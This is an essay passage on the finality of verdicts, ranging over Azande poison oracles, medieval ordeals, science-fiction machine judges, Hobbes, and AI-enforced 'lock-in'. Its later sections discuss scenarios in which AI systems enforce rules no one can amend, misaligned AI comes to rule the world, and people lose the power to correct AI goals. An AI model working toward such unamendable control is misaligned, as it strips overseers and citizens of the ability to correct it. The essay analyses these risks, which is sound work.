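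The second test protects the neighbour from bias caused by the strength of the poison. Suppose a batch kills 70% of birds, whatever the question. With a single test, the man would accuse his neighbour 70% of the time. With two, there is a 21% chance that the first bird dies and the second lives, which confirms the accusation, and a 21% chance of the opposite, which clears the neighbour. The other 58% of attempts are void. When the result is valid, the neighbour therefore has a 50% chance of being found guilty, which is no better than a coin toss. This holds for stronger or weaker poison too, as long as some birds die and some live.

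When a charge was serious, such as adultery or murder by witchcraft, the prince's own poison oracle had to confirm the result of a private test, and nobody could appeal against its verdict. Without this rule, two families could each consult their own poison, get opposite answers and quarrel indefinitely. The prince's verdicts were final because of his rank, although his poison was no more accurate than anyone else's.

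When later events contradicted a verdict, the Azande could explain that somebody had gathered the wrong plant, the operator had broken a taboo on certain foods or on sex, the poison was too old, a ghost was angry, or a witch had interfered. Each explanation applied to one consultation and assumed that the oracle worked when people used it properly. The Azande did throw away poison that killed every bird or none, and many of them doubted the honesty of individual witch-doctors. But secrecy made contradictions between verdicts hard to notice. When a family used magic to avenge a death, only close relatives and the prince knew whose later death they counted as the revenge, so other families could not compare it with their own verdicts. The private tribunal hearings on Robodebt also made similar cases hard to compare.

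Obeying a verdict could also require little of the accused. A man accused of making someone ill usually received the dead bird's wing, blew water on it and said he wished the patient well. Because the Azande thought a witch might do harm without knowing it, he could go along with the verdict without confessing to anything. Evans-Pritchard kept a supply of the poison for his own household, followed its results, and thought this as good a way to run his affairs as any other he knew. It may have been for decisions such as when to travel, where any definite answer ends the hesitation. But someone whom the prince's oracle found guilty of murder had much more to lose from a random verdict.

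### Who would carry the iron

European courts used ordeals from about the ninth century to the thirteenth, mainly in criminal cases where they had an accusation but no convincing evidence. In the hot iron ordeal, the accused carried a piece of heated iron a few paces, and a priest sealed the hand in a bandage and unwrapped it three days later. A clean hand meant God had declared the person innocent, and a festering one meant guilt. In the cold water ordeal, the innocent sank and the guilty floated. *The Legitimacy of Medieval Proof* (2015) describes how historians once dismissed such methods as barbaric and irrational, while later historians looked for the functions they served.

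Leeson (2012) argues in *Ordeals* that ordeals correctly sorted the guilty from the innocent because people believed in them. Suppose a farmer accuses his neighbour of stealing a cow, and both believe that God decides whether carrying a hot iron will burn the neighbour. If the neighbour is guilty, he expects to burn his hand and then be punished for theft, so he prefers to confess or settle. If he is innocent, he expects God to protect him, so he agrees to carry the iron. The priest can therefore infer that anyone willing to carry it is innocent, and can make sure that he passes.

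The rules gave priests many chances to do this. A tenth-century English law allowed only the priest and the accused in the church once the fire was lit. The witnesses who came in later stood along the walls, and the iron lay on dying coals until the priest finished his last prayer. He also sprinkled the accused's hand with holy water and decided for himself what counted as a foul wound. Leeson does not think it matters whether priests saw this as cheating, since they may have regarded themselves as God's instruments.

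If everyone believed fully in the ordeal, only innocent people would take it, and the priest could let them all pass. But a guilty man who suspects that the priest controls the result may take the ordeal in the hope of passing. To deter him, the priest has to fail some people who take it, even though he thinks they are innocent.

Suppose the accused rates the harm of losing at 100 and the harm of confessing or settling at 40. Everyone thinks there is a 30% chance that God decides and a 70% chance that the priest does. If the priest passes everybody, a guilty man's expected harm is 30, so he takes the ordeal. If the priest fails 15%, it rises to 40.5, and he settles. An innocent man's expected harm is only 10.5, so he still carries the iron. As belief weakens, more innocent people are punished, because the priest has to fail more people to deter the guilty. If people thought there was only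 a 10% chance that God decided, he would have to fail more than a third, but if he failed more than about 44%, the innocent would refuse too.

### What the registers show

The largest surviving record of ordeals comes from Várad, Hungary (now Oradea, Romania), where clergy kept a register between 1208 and 1235. Leeson counts 308 cases, of which 100 ended in a settlement or withdrawal. In the other 208, 130 people passed (62.5%) and 78 failed. Makó Lupescu (1999), in *The Trial by Hot Iron Ceremony*, counts the register by person and finds 222 cleared and 101 guilty, a pass rate of 69%. English royal records give results for only 19 people, 17 of whom passed, including all three who carried hot iron.

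Red-hot iron should have injured almost everybody, so the figures are good evidence that the iron was often cooler than it should have been, or that priests judged wounds leniently. English judges also seem to have wanted people to pass. Sinking counted as passing the water ordeal, and lean men usually sink, while women more often float. Between 1194 and 1208, judges sent 79 of 84 accused men to the water and all seven accused women to the iron.

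None of this shows that the right people passed. A priest who spared two-thirds of the accused out of pity, or at random, would have left the same register, and some historians think ordeals were mainly a way of showing mercy. A proper test of Leeson's claim would require knowing who was guilty, but courts used ordeals when they could not find out. One man was hanged for murder after failing an ordeal, and his supposed victim came home a few weeks later. Leeson says such discoveries were rare, but with so little other evidence, they would have been rare even if the verdicts were often wrong.

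The failures at Várad are also awkward for his theory. In its simplest form, only innocent people take the ordeal, so all 78 who failed would have been innocent. He suggests that priests might have identified some guilty people during the days of prayer before the ordeal, which would reduce that number. But he also says that medieval belief was strong, so priests needed to fail only a modest share of people. If losing costs 100 and belief is 80%, the 37.5% failure rate is the lowest that would deter the guilty only if settling costs about 88. If settling costs 40, that failure rate implies a belief of only 4%.

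*Just one long ordeal?*, a History News Network blog post, objects that a priest could rig an acquittal but not easily a conviction, yet some people failed. This is not convincing for hot iron, because the priest only had to leave it hot. The post's better objection is that a guilty man who was sure he would fail should have settled long before the court ordered an ordeal.

Some people did give up at the last moment. Makó Lupescu found 61 cases in which the parties settled at Várad, 29 in which one or both did not arrive, and 26 that ended in a confession or withdrawal. In 1220 a man named Saden was ready to carry the iron in a dispute over an ox when his opponent, Zauida, dropped the case and said he had mistaken the animal for his own. This is roughly what Leeson's theory predicts. Some guilty people may have waited, hoping the other side would back down first. But anyone who failed to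 appear was declared guilty, and some may have been ill or unable to travel. Similarly, some claimants in Michigan never saw the notices that led to findings of fraud.

In 32 cases at Várad, someone other than the accused carried the iron. One man carried it for his daughter and was burned, while another carried it for his sick brother and was cleared. Leeson replies that substitutes were uncommon and that a guilty person would still expect to lose. He is right about the verdict, but someone else's hand would be burned, so the guilty person would have less reason to refuse the ordeal. In another 21 cases, one person carried the iron for a whole community, so the result could not distinguish its guilty members from its innocent ones.

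Makó Lupescu argues instead that God was judging whether a person or group was "pure" and "just", not whether a particular fact was true. Before carrying the iron, a person fasted for three days, was shaved and put on a special shirt, which took the quarrel out of its everyday setting. If she is right, people may have obeyed the result because the ceremony restored someone's standing, and they were not asking Leeson's question about accuracy. The two accounts are compatible in some cases, since a person may lose standing because neighbours think he stole an ox.

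Believers could also explain a doubtful result without questioning the method. According to *God of Justice*, they increasingly said that God had chosen to give a wrongdoer a second chance, much as the Azande blamed a broken taboo.

### What stopped the priests

The Church ended official priestly participation in ordeals at the Fourth Lateran Council in 1215, under Pope Innocent III. In the English text of *Fourth Council of Lateran*, canon 18 forbids clerics to "confer a rite of blessing or consecration" on ordeals by water or hot iron. It also bars them from surgery and from commanding mercenaries, as part of a general effort to keep clergy away from bloodshed.

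Critics in the Church also objected that the Bible did not authorise these ordeals, and that a priest who asked for a miracle on demand was tempting God, which the Bible forbids. Baldwin's *The Intellectual Preparation for the Canon of 1215 against Ordeals* (1961) traces papal condemnations back to the ninth century, though some later popes had allowed exceptions. Twelfth-century church lawyers, most of them hostile to ordeals, collected these conflicting rulings and tried to reconcile them. As far as the record shows, nobody ended the practice because they had counted its wrong verdicts.

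The canon did not forbid secular courts from using hot iron without a priest, and Pope Honorius III extended the ban to secular law only in 1222. But Denmark had already given up ordeals by 1216, and England by 1219. The last known ordeal in Hungary, where clergy continued to take part, was in 1234.

Leeson treats this as evidence that ordeals depended on belief. He points out that trial by combat, which the council also condemned, lasted centuries longer in some countries, and that two men could fight without a blessing. His explanation is plausible, but rulers may also have stopped using ordeals because they respected the Church's decision or because nobody else could perform the ceremony. Baldwin adds that courts were already moving towards juries and formal inquiries. Whatever the reason, people stopped using a final procedure when the institution behind it withdrew its authority. The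 Azande poison oracle similarly lost legal authority when colonial courts refused to accept it as proof of adultery.

### Five stories about obedience

In historical cases, people obeyed verdicts out of some mix of belief, fear, habit and the power of whoever enforced them. A writer can invent a world in which only one of these matters, so the five stories below work as thought experiments, although they were also written to entertain.

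Gordon Dickson's "Computers Don't Argue" (1965) is a story told through letters and official notices. A book club sends Walter Child the wrong book, Robert Louis Stevenson's *Kidnapped*, and keeps billing him after he returns it. The debt reaches the courts, whose computers treat the title as a crime and Stevenson as its victim. Since Stevenson is dead, the charge becomes murder, and Child is sentenced to death. The governor issues a pardon, but the routing system returns it because he left out a number, with instructions to resubmit it with his superior's signature.

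Child's sentence is final in practice even though the law still provides a remedy. Each office treats the previous office's record as fact, and anyone who wants to correct it has to use the same system. Several people can see that the record is absurd, so this is not automation bias. Dickson is testing the assumption that a power to override is enough. A pardon also has to reach whoever carries out the sentence before they do so. The story's form leaves out anyone who might telephone the prison. It also gives nobody a reason to slow down as the stakes rise from a few dollars to a man's life, although real legal systems usually add checks when a life is at stake.

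In Philip K. Dick's "The Minority Report" (1956), three people called precogs foresee crimes, and the police detain the future criminals. When the precogs disagree, the police act on the majority. The head of the programme, John Anderton, learns that two of the three reports predict he will murder a man he has never met. He eventually discovers that the majority is an illusion, because those two reports describe different futures. In the first report, Anderton commits the murder. In the second, he has read the first and changes his mind. In the third, he has read the second and kills after all.

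These verdicts are even harder to check than the decisions in the bail study, because Dick's police detain everyone the system names, leaving nobody free for comparison. Dick tests the premise that agreement between deciders is a good reason to trust them, and shows that it matters why they agree. He writes little about ordinary suspects, who never see their reports and so cannot respond to them as Anderton does. He also doesn't explain how anyone could find out how many of the detainees would have committed no crime.

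People in both stories fight the verdicts, but in the *Star Trek* episode "A Taste of Armageddon" (1967) they accept them. Two planets have been at war for 500 years and now fight by computer. The machines simulate an attack and list the casualties, who must report to a disintegration chamber within a day. A treaty makes the lists final. If either planet stops killing the people on its list, the other will attack with real weapons. Captain Kirk, whose crew the computers have also listed as dead, destroys the machines and leaves the planets to choose between a real war and peace.

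The victims obey because they think disobedience would cause something worse, and because buildings, hospitals and schools survive each attack, so nobody has to believe that the computer is correct. An appeal would be hard to allow, since saving one person would leave the planet one death short and might look like cheating. The episode tests whether people will accept a terrible rule if the alternative seems worse. But it doesn't explain how each planet verifies that the other's citizens have died, or why so few people run away. A government with neither a reliable check nor a willing population would soon have to rely on force, and we would then learn little about obedience from the arrangement.

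Isaac Asimov makes the best case for the machines in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), where four computers called the Machines manage the world economy well. Then small faults appear, such as a delayed canal and a surplus of steel. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, suspects that people who oppose the Machines are ignoring their instructions. The robot expert Susan Calvin concludes that the Machines expected this and have adjusted their instructions so that the disobedience does little harm to humanity and the opponents lose their influence.

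If Calvin is right, refusing an instruction can't change the outcome, because the Machines have already allowed for the refusal. This makes their decisions more final than any rule against appeals could. The story raises the question of whether people would still have grounds for complaint if the decider were right about what was good for everyone. An official who loses his post would, because he never learns why and cannot reply. Asimov also gives no way to check Calvin's theory. She could take a canal that opened on time or one that opened late as evidence that the Machines work well, so an outsider could not tell a perfect Machine from a faulty one defended by a loyal expert. The Azande protected their oracle with similar explanations.

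In the film *Mercy* (2026), directed by Timur Bekmambetov, a Los Angeles detective accused of murdering his wife wakes up in a courtroom, strapped to a chair in front of an AI judge, a system he had championed. He has 90 minutes to lower its estimate of his guilt below a set threshold, or the chair will kill him. He can search cameras, phones and official records from where he sits.

The verdict is final because the execution follows immediately, so later evidence could clear the defendant's name but not save his life. The film tests the idea that a fair trial can be very short if the defendant has enough data. Casting a detective as the defendant makes this look workable, because he knows what to search for and whom to call. A frightened cleaner with the same access might spend the first hour learning to use it. The 90-minute limit is much shorter than the three days allowed at Várad before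 anyone inspected the hand. It also favours whoever prepared the evidence beforehand, and it adds more to the film's suspense than it would to the fairness of a real trial.

### What has happened and what has not

Parts of three of the stories resemble documented cases, but the resemblance is to how the decisions worked and not to the punishments.

| Fictional mechanism | Closest documented counterpart | Main difference |
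|---|---|---|
| One office's error becomes the next office's fact (Dickson) | Michigan's automatic fraud findings led to seized wages and tax refunds | People lost money, and the state later reversed most of the findings it reviewed |
| The state detains people because of a forecast (Dick) | American judges see risk scores when they decide on bail | A judge decides, and can reject the score |
| People report for death because a computer has listed them (*Star Trek*) | None known | |
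| Machines that are always right allow for disobedience (Asimov) | None known | |
| The accused must disprove the machine's case before a deadline (*Mercy*) | Robodebt recipients had to disprove an average | The result was a debt, which a tribunal could cancel |

In Dick's story, agreement hides a shared weakness, and something similar happened when language models chose the same wrong answers. But no court is known to let a machine convict someone of murder and carry out the sentence.

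Even a close match does not make the rest of a plot likely. Dickson's story needs perhaps six failures in a row. If each had a one-in-ten chance and they were independent, the chain would occur once in a million bills, or about 50 times a year in a country that sent out 50 million bills annually. If each had a one-in-a-hundred chance, it would occur once in a trillion bills. If the failures shared a cause, the chain could be much more common than in either calculation. The story is not evidence for any of these rates, because Dickson decided that every check would fail.

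Writers also choose stories about failure, since few people would read about a program that correctly refused a heating allowance. Adding details to a story can make it more convincing, even though it makes the story less probable. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that people often rate a detailed scenario as more likely than a vaguer one that includes it, although the detailed one can't be more likely.

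A story can suggest something to test. For example, an agency that seizes wages could have an official cancel a test order on the Friday before a public holiday and check whether the cancellation reaches the employer before the next payday.

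## Whether something must always have the last word

The finality of the prince's poison oracle kept Azande families from quarrelling indefinitely, and a similar argument supports giving a machine the last word:

1. Anyone who reviews a decision can make a mistake.
2. If the risk of a mistake always justified another review, no case would ever end.
3. Every case has to end.
4. So some fallible decider must have the last word.
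5. The last word should go to the most accurate decider.
6. So if a machine is the most accurate, nobody should be able to correct it.

### Hobbes's sovereign

Thomas Hobbes gave a version of this regress in *Leviathan. The Second Part* (1651). He thought that if nobody had the power to settle disputes about property and law, people would go back to settling them by force. Some of his opponents wanted the sovereign to be subject to the law. Hobbes replied that somebody would then have to judge and punish the sovereign, which would make that judge a new sovereign. A third would have to judge the second, and so on "continually without end".

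Hobbes's argument gives less support to making a machine's verdicts final than it seems to. He wanted a sovereign because he thought almost any settled answer was better than civil war, so the sovereign's accuracy matters little to his argument. Like Hart and Jackson, he did not think having the last word made anyone right, and he accepted that a sovereign could act wickedly and even put an innocent person to death.

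Hobbes does not support rules that nobody can change, either. Athens once made it a capital offence to propose renewing a war over the island of Salamis. In Hobbes's account, the statesman Solon had to pretend to be mad to propose it, in verse, and without this trick the Athenians would always have had an enemy nearby. Hobbes told the story to show how dangerous it is to limit a government's power even slightly. A machine that enforced the ban on everyone, mad or sane, would have limited the government's power further by blocking Solon's trick.

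Hobbes also left people some freedom to disobey. Even a justly condemned man may refuse an order to kill himself, because nobody can give up the right to defend his own body. The citizens in *Star Trek* who report to the disintegration chamber therefore give up more than he asked of anyone. But he allowed nobody to resist the sovereign in defence of another person, guilty or innocent.

### Ending a case without a final decider

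Courts have good reasons to end disputes. A winner needs to know that she can spend the money or build on the land. Witnesses forget, other people are waiting for a hearing, and a rich loser could otherwise keep suing until his opponent gave up. Courts therefore refuse to rehear a claim already settled between the same parties, under a rule called *res judicata* (Latin for "a matter decided").

The rule can leave a wrong result in place. In *Federated Department Stores v. Moitie* (1981), a trial court had dismissed seven similar lawsuits by shoppers who accused several stores of fixing prices. The plaintiffs in five appealed and won the right to continue. The plaintiffs in the other two had not appealed, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that they could not sue again, even if the dismissal was wrong. By then, the appeals court had corrected the trial court's view of the law for everyone else.

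A case can end while its decider remains open to correction. Even if every case must have a last decision, the same decider need not make it every time, just as every game of chess has a last move but no single move ends every game.

Homer Plessy's case shows several kinds of correction that can follow a verdict. In 1896 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Louisiana law under which he was being prosecuted for sitting in a railway carriage reserved for white passengers. He pleaded guilty and paid a $25 fine. By 1954, when the court rejected segregation in public schools, all the justices who ruled against him had left the court. Congress banned segregation in many other places in 1964, and Louisiana's governor pardoned Plessy in 2022. He had been dead for almost a century by then, so his case is a poor argument for slow correction, but none of these changes required the courts to keep it open.

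Citizens can also refuse to obey. After Britain introduced a flat-rate local tax, known as the poll tax, in 1989 and 1990, millions of people did not pay it. The government announced in 1991 that it would replace the tax.

Hobbes would object that somebody must decide which of these powers prevails when they conflict. He thought that divided powers destroy each other. But correction can run in a circle, as when voters choose legislators, legislators make laws, and judges apply those laws to elections. Everyone in the circle can be corrected by someone else in it. Such an arrangement can produce deadlock, and the United States had a civil war under one, but undivided monarchies have had civil wars too.

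The claim that the last word should go to the most accurate decider also leaves out what happens to errors over time. Suppose a machine decides 100,000 cases a year under rules that nobody can change, and 1% of its rulings are wrong. Human courts with the same caseload start at 3%, but halve their error rate every ten years because people find and fix their faults. The courts make 30,000 errors in the first decade and the machine makes 10,000. The courts' total stays higher for almost 60 years, but then the machine's overtakes it and keeps growing by 1,000 a year, while the courts' total never reaches 60,000. Someone with a case next week might still sensibly choose the machine, but the best choice would be to use the machine and keep the power to correct it.

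### When the machine also enforces

All these ways of correcting a decider depend on people's cooperation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that people currently make, interpret and enforce the law, and that police officers and soldiers can refuse orders. A machine that both decided cases and carried out its rulings would change what each of these checks requires.

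| Check | Who makes it work now | What it would need with a machine |
|---|---|---|
| A new law | Officials who apply it | A legislature that can change the program |
| Overruling | Later judges who reject an earlier rule | A decider that can depart from the rule, or a person who can change it |
| A pardon | A jailer who opens the door | A command that reaches the machine in time |
| Replacing officials | Officials who leave when their term ends | Someone who can switch the machine off |
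| Refusing to obey | Taxpayers, soldiers and employers | A task for which the machine still needs people |

The first four can survive if the designers provide for them and somebody outside the system can use them. Refusal is the hardest to preserve. When Ruth Pell's agency recovered its £360, her employer had to make the deductions and could at least have asked questions. A program with access to her bank account could take the money without involving her employer.

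*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) suggests that AI agents could for the first time make "perfect enforcement" possible, by finding and punishing even the smallest offences. Companies or authoritarian governments might direct those agents, or the agents might act on their own if people lost control of them. Many offences now go unpunished because enforcers have limited staff and attention. This is unfair to the people who are caught, but it also lets a society live with outdated laws until it repeals them.

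An argument on the other side comes from President Ulysses Grant, who said in his 1869 inaugural address that he knew no better way to get a bad law repealed than to enforce it strictly. If every driver got a fine for going one mile per hour over the limit, voters would soon demand a change. But this works only if the people who suffer under a law can still repeal it.

### Rules that could last a million years

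Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, consider whether an institution could keep and enforce the same rules almost for ever. They assume that people have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. Their argument has three main premises:

1. AGI would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of rules or values without losing any information.
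2. With enough investment, people could build AI systems that interpreted those rules faithfully and kept carrying them out.
3. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, nobody on Earth could overthrow it.

They conclude that it could pursue its goals for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

Preserving the information is the easiest part. An institution could keep copies of its rules in many places and restore any copy that differed from the majority. If each of three copies had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of an error at a given point in the text, the chance that at least two were wrong there would be about three in a million. More copies would reduce that chance further.

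Rules also need interpretation. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology, but an institution could store an AI judge that had learned its founders' views in detail. When a hard case arose, the institution could restart the judge from the original copy, so that nothing it had learned since could have changed its values. It could run many copies, give them the facts in different orders and compare their answers. Other AI systems could supervise the ones doing everyday work, test them in simulations and reset them often.

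If an argument kept changing the judges' values, a cautious institution could stop them from hearing it. At the extreme, the institution could halt philosophy and technological progress altogether. Claimants before such a court would always get a fresh hearing, but the judge would have learned nothing from previous hearings.

Governments have fallen because of foreign invasions, the deaths of their leaders, new technologies and rebellions by their own supporters. A world government run by AI would have no foreign enemies and would not need human soldiers. It could, if necessary, assign an AI system to watch each person, though Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think much less surveillance would probably be enough. They estimate that renting roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses cost about $10 an hour in 2022, and they expect the price to fall.

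They argue only that such an institution is feasible, and they accept that almost nobody may want one. They consider the premises about storage and defence solid but are less sure that AI systems would stay faithful, because learning might change a system's values in ways they cannot rule out. Nobody yet knows how to reliably give advanced AI the intended goals. If that problem remains unsolved, they expect AI systems with the wrong goals to rule the world, rather than a return to ordinary human government. They also say that meeting an alien civilisation could end the arrangement. Leaving that aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

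That is a bold estimate. For an institution to have a 90% chance of lasting even a million years, its risk of collapse could be no more than about one in ten million each year. No trial lasting a few decades could show that the risk was so low. The institution might become safer as it learned from its mistakes, as they suggest, but it would have to survive those mistakes first. Still, a set of rules that lasted only 300 years would outlive everyone who agreed to it, and expecting it to last that long requires much less confidence in the technology.

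### Promises that nobody can break

One reason to want such rules is that governments struggle to make promises others believe. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes "treaty bots", AI systems that could verifiably enforce an agreement between two parties. Suppose two countries would each destroy their missiles if they were sure the other would too. A treaty bot that both trusted could inspect the sites and penalize either country for cheating.

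Such an agreement could also continue forever, even if both countries came to regret it. But most treaties don't need to be permanent. Each country fears that the other will leave without its consent, so it is enough to prevent that. If both want to end the treaty, ending it breaks no promise between them. Permanence would matter mainly if the treaty protected a third country, or if one side might bully the other into consenting.

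A threat is different, because the power to cancel it makes it less believable. The same paper mentions countries that commit themselves irrevocably to retaliate against an attack with weapons of mass destruction, even if retaliation would hurt them too. This might deter an attack, but it also removes the person who might notice a false alarm. If a faulty sensor had a one-in-1,000 chance of triggering retaliation each year, the chance of at least one false retaliation in a century would be almost 10%.

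Permanent rules might also prevent coups. A general who wants to arrest members of parliament currently needs soldiers to do it, and some may refuse. Automated forces might obey whoever had the password. A fixed rule against using them on parliament would replace the check that soldiers provided by being able to refuse. The general would then try to control whoever could amend the rule, so the protection depends on how secure the amendment procedure is.

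*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States might guarantee that its AI systems would not help it trample on other countries. The guarantee would also have to cover any systems they help build, which is presumably harder than controlling one generation. The paper acknowledges that the same technology could lock in badly chosen or malicious principles, and that it would suppress people's ability to change an AI system's goals, which many researchers consider necessary for preventing accidents.

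### Errors and changed minds

Perfect preservation also preserves mistakes. If the founders typed Pell's income limit as £1,020 instead of £1,200, every copy would contain the wrong figure, and the error correction would restore it in any copy that changed. The stored judge might work out the intended limit and apply it, but only if the founders had allowed it to put their intentions above their text.

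Founders can also write exactly what they mean and be wrong. The American constitution of 1787 stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and another clause barred amending this before then. Congress banned the trade as soon as the period ended. If neither clause had had an end date and a machine had enforced them, later Americans could not have acted on their changed views. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that people can never specify everything they value, so a permanent set of values will exclude things that later generations consider important, such as the welfare of digital minds.

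One reply is to make only a few things permanent. Germany's constitution forbids amendments that would abolish its protection of human dignity or its basic democratic principles, and few people regard this as tyranny. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman similarly suggest an institution that resists every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. This seems much better than making a tax code permanent, but somebody still has to decide what counts as a vote. Founders in 1800 might have given the vote only to men who owned property, and a machine built to preserve democracy under that definition would have kept excluding everyone else.

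Another reply is to let rules expire. Thomas Jefferson proposed in 1789 that every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years, so that no generation could bind the next. James Madison answered that people would stop relying on laws that were about to lapse. His objection applies to a treaty bot too, because a country that knew its treaty would end in December might start rebuilding its missiles in secret in June. The two governments could reduce this risk by deciding several years early whether to renew.

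### Would people keep the power to amend?

People could lose the power to amend the law without anyone deciding to make the law permanent. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. If AI did most of this work, governments would have less reason to listen to citizens. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law was. The right to amend the law could become like the right to appeal in Michigan, which existed but corrected few of the errors.

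Using the state to protect people's incomes could make this worse. If citizens lived on payments that the government funded by taxing AI companies, they would depend on the government more than it depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that are funded by oil revenue and so need their citizens' taxes less. Norway is a partial counterexample, because it has had large oil revenues for decades and remains a democracy. However, it was a democracy before it found oil, and it still needs Norwegians to pay taxes and run its public services.

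Kulveit and colleagues make an argument about incentives. They do not measure how much influence people have lost, but they propose ways to start measuring it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises their scenario and a similar one by Kasirzadeh, notes that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while governments still needed human clerks and soldiers, those people could refuse to carry out a bad rule.
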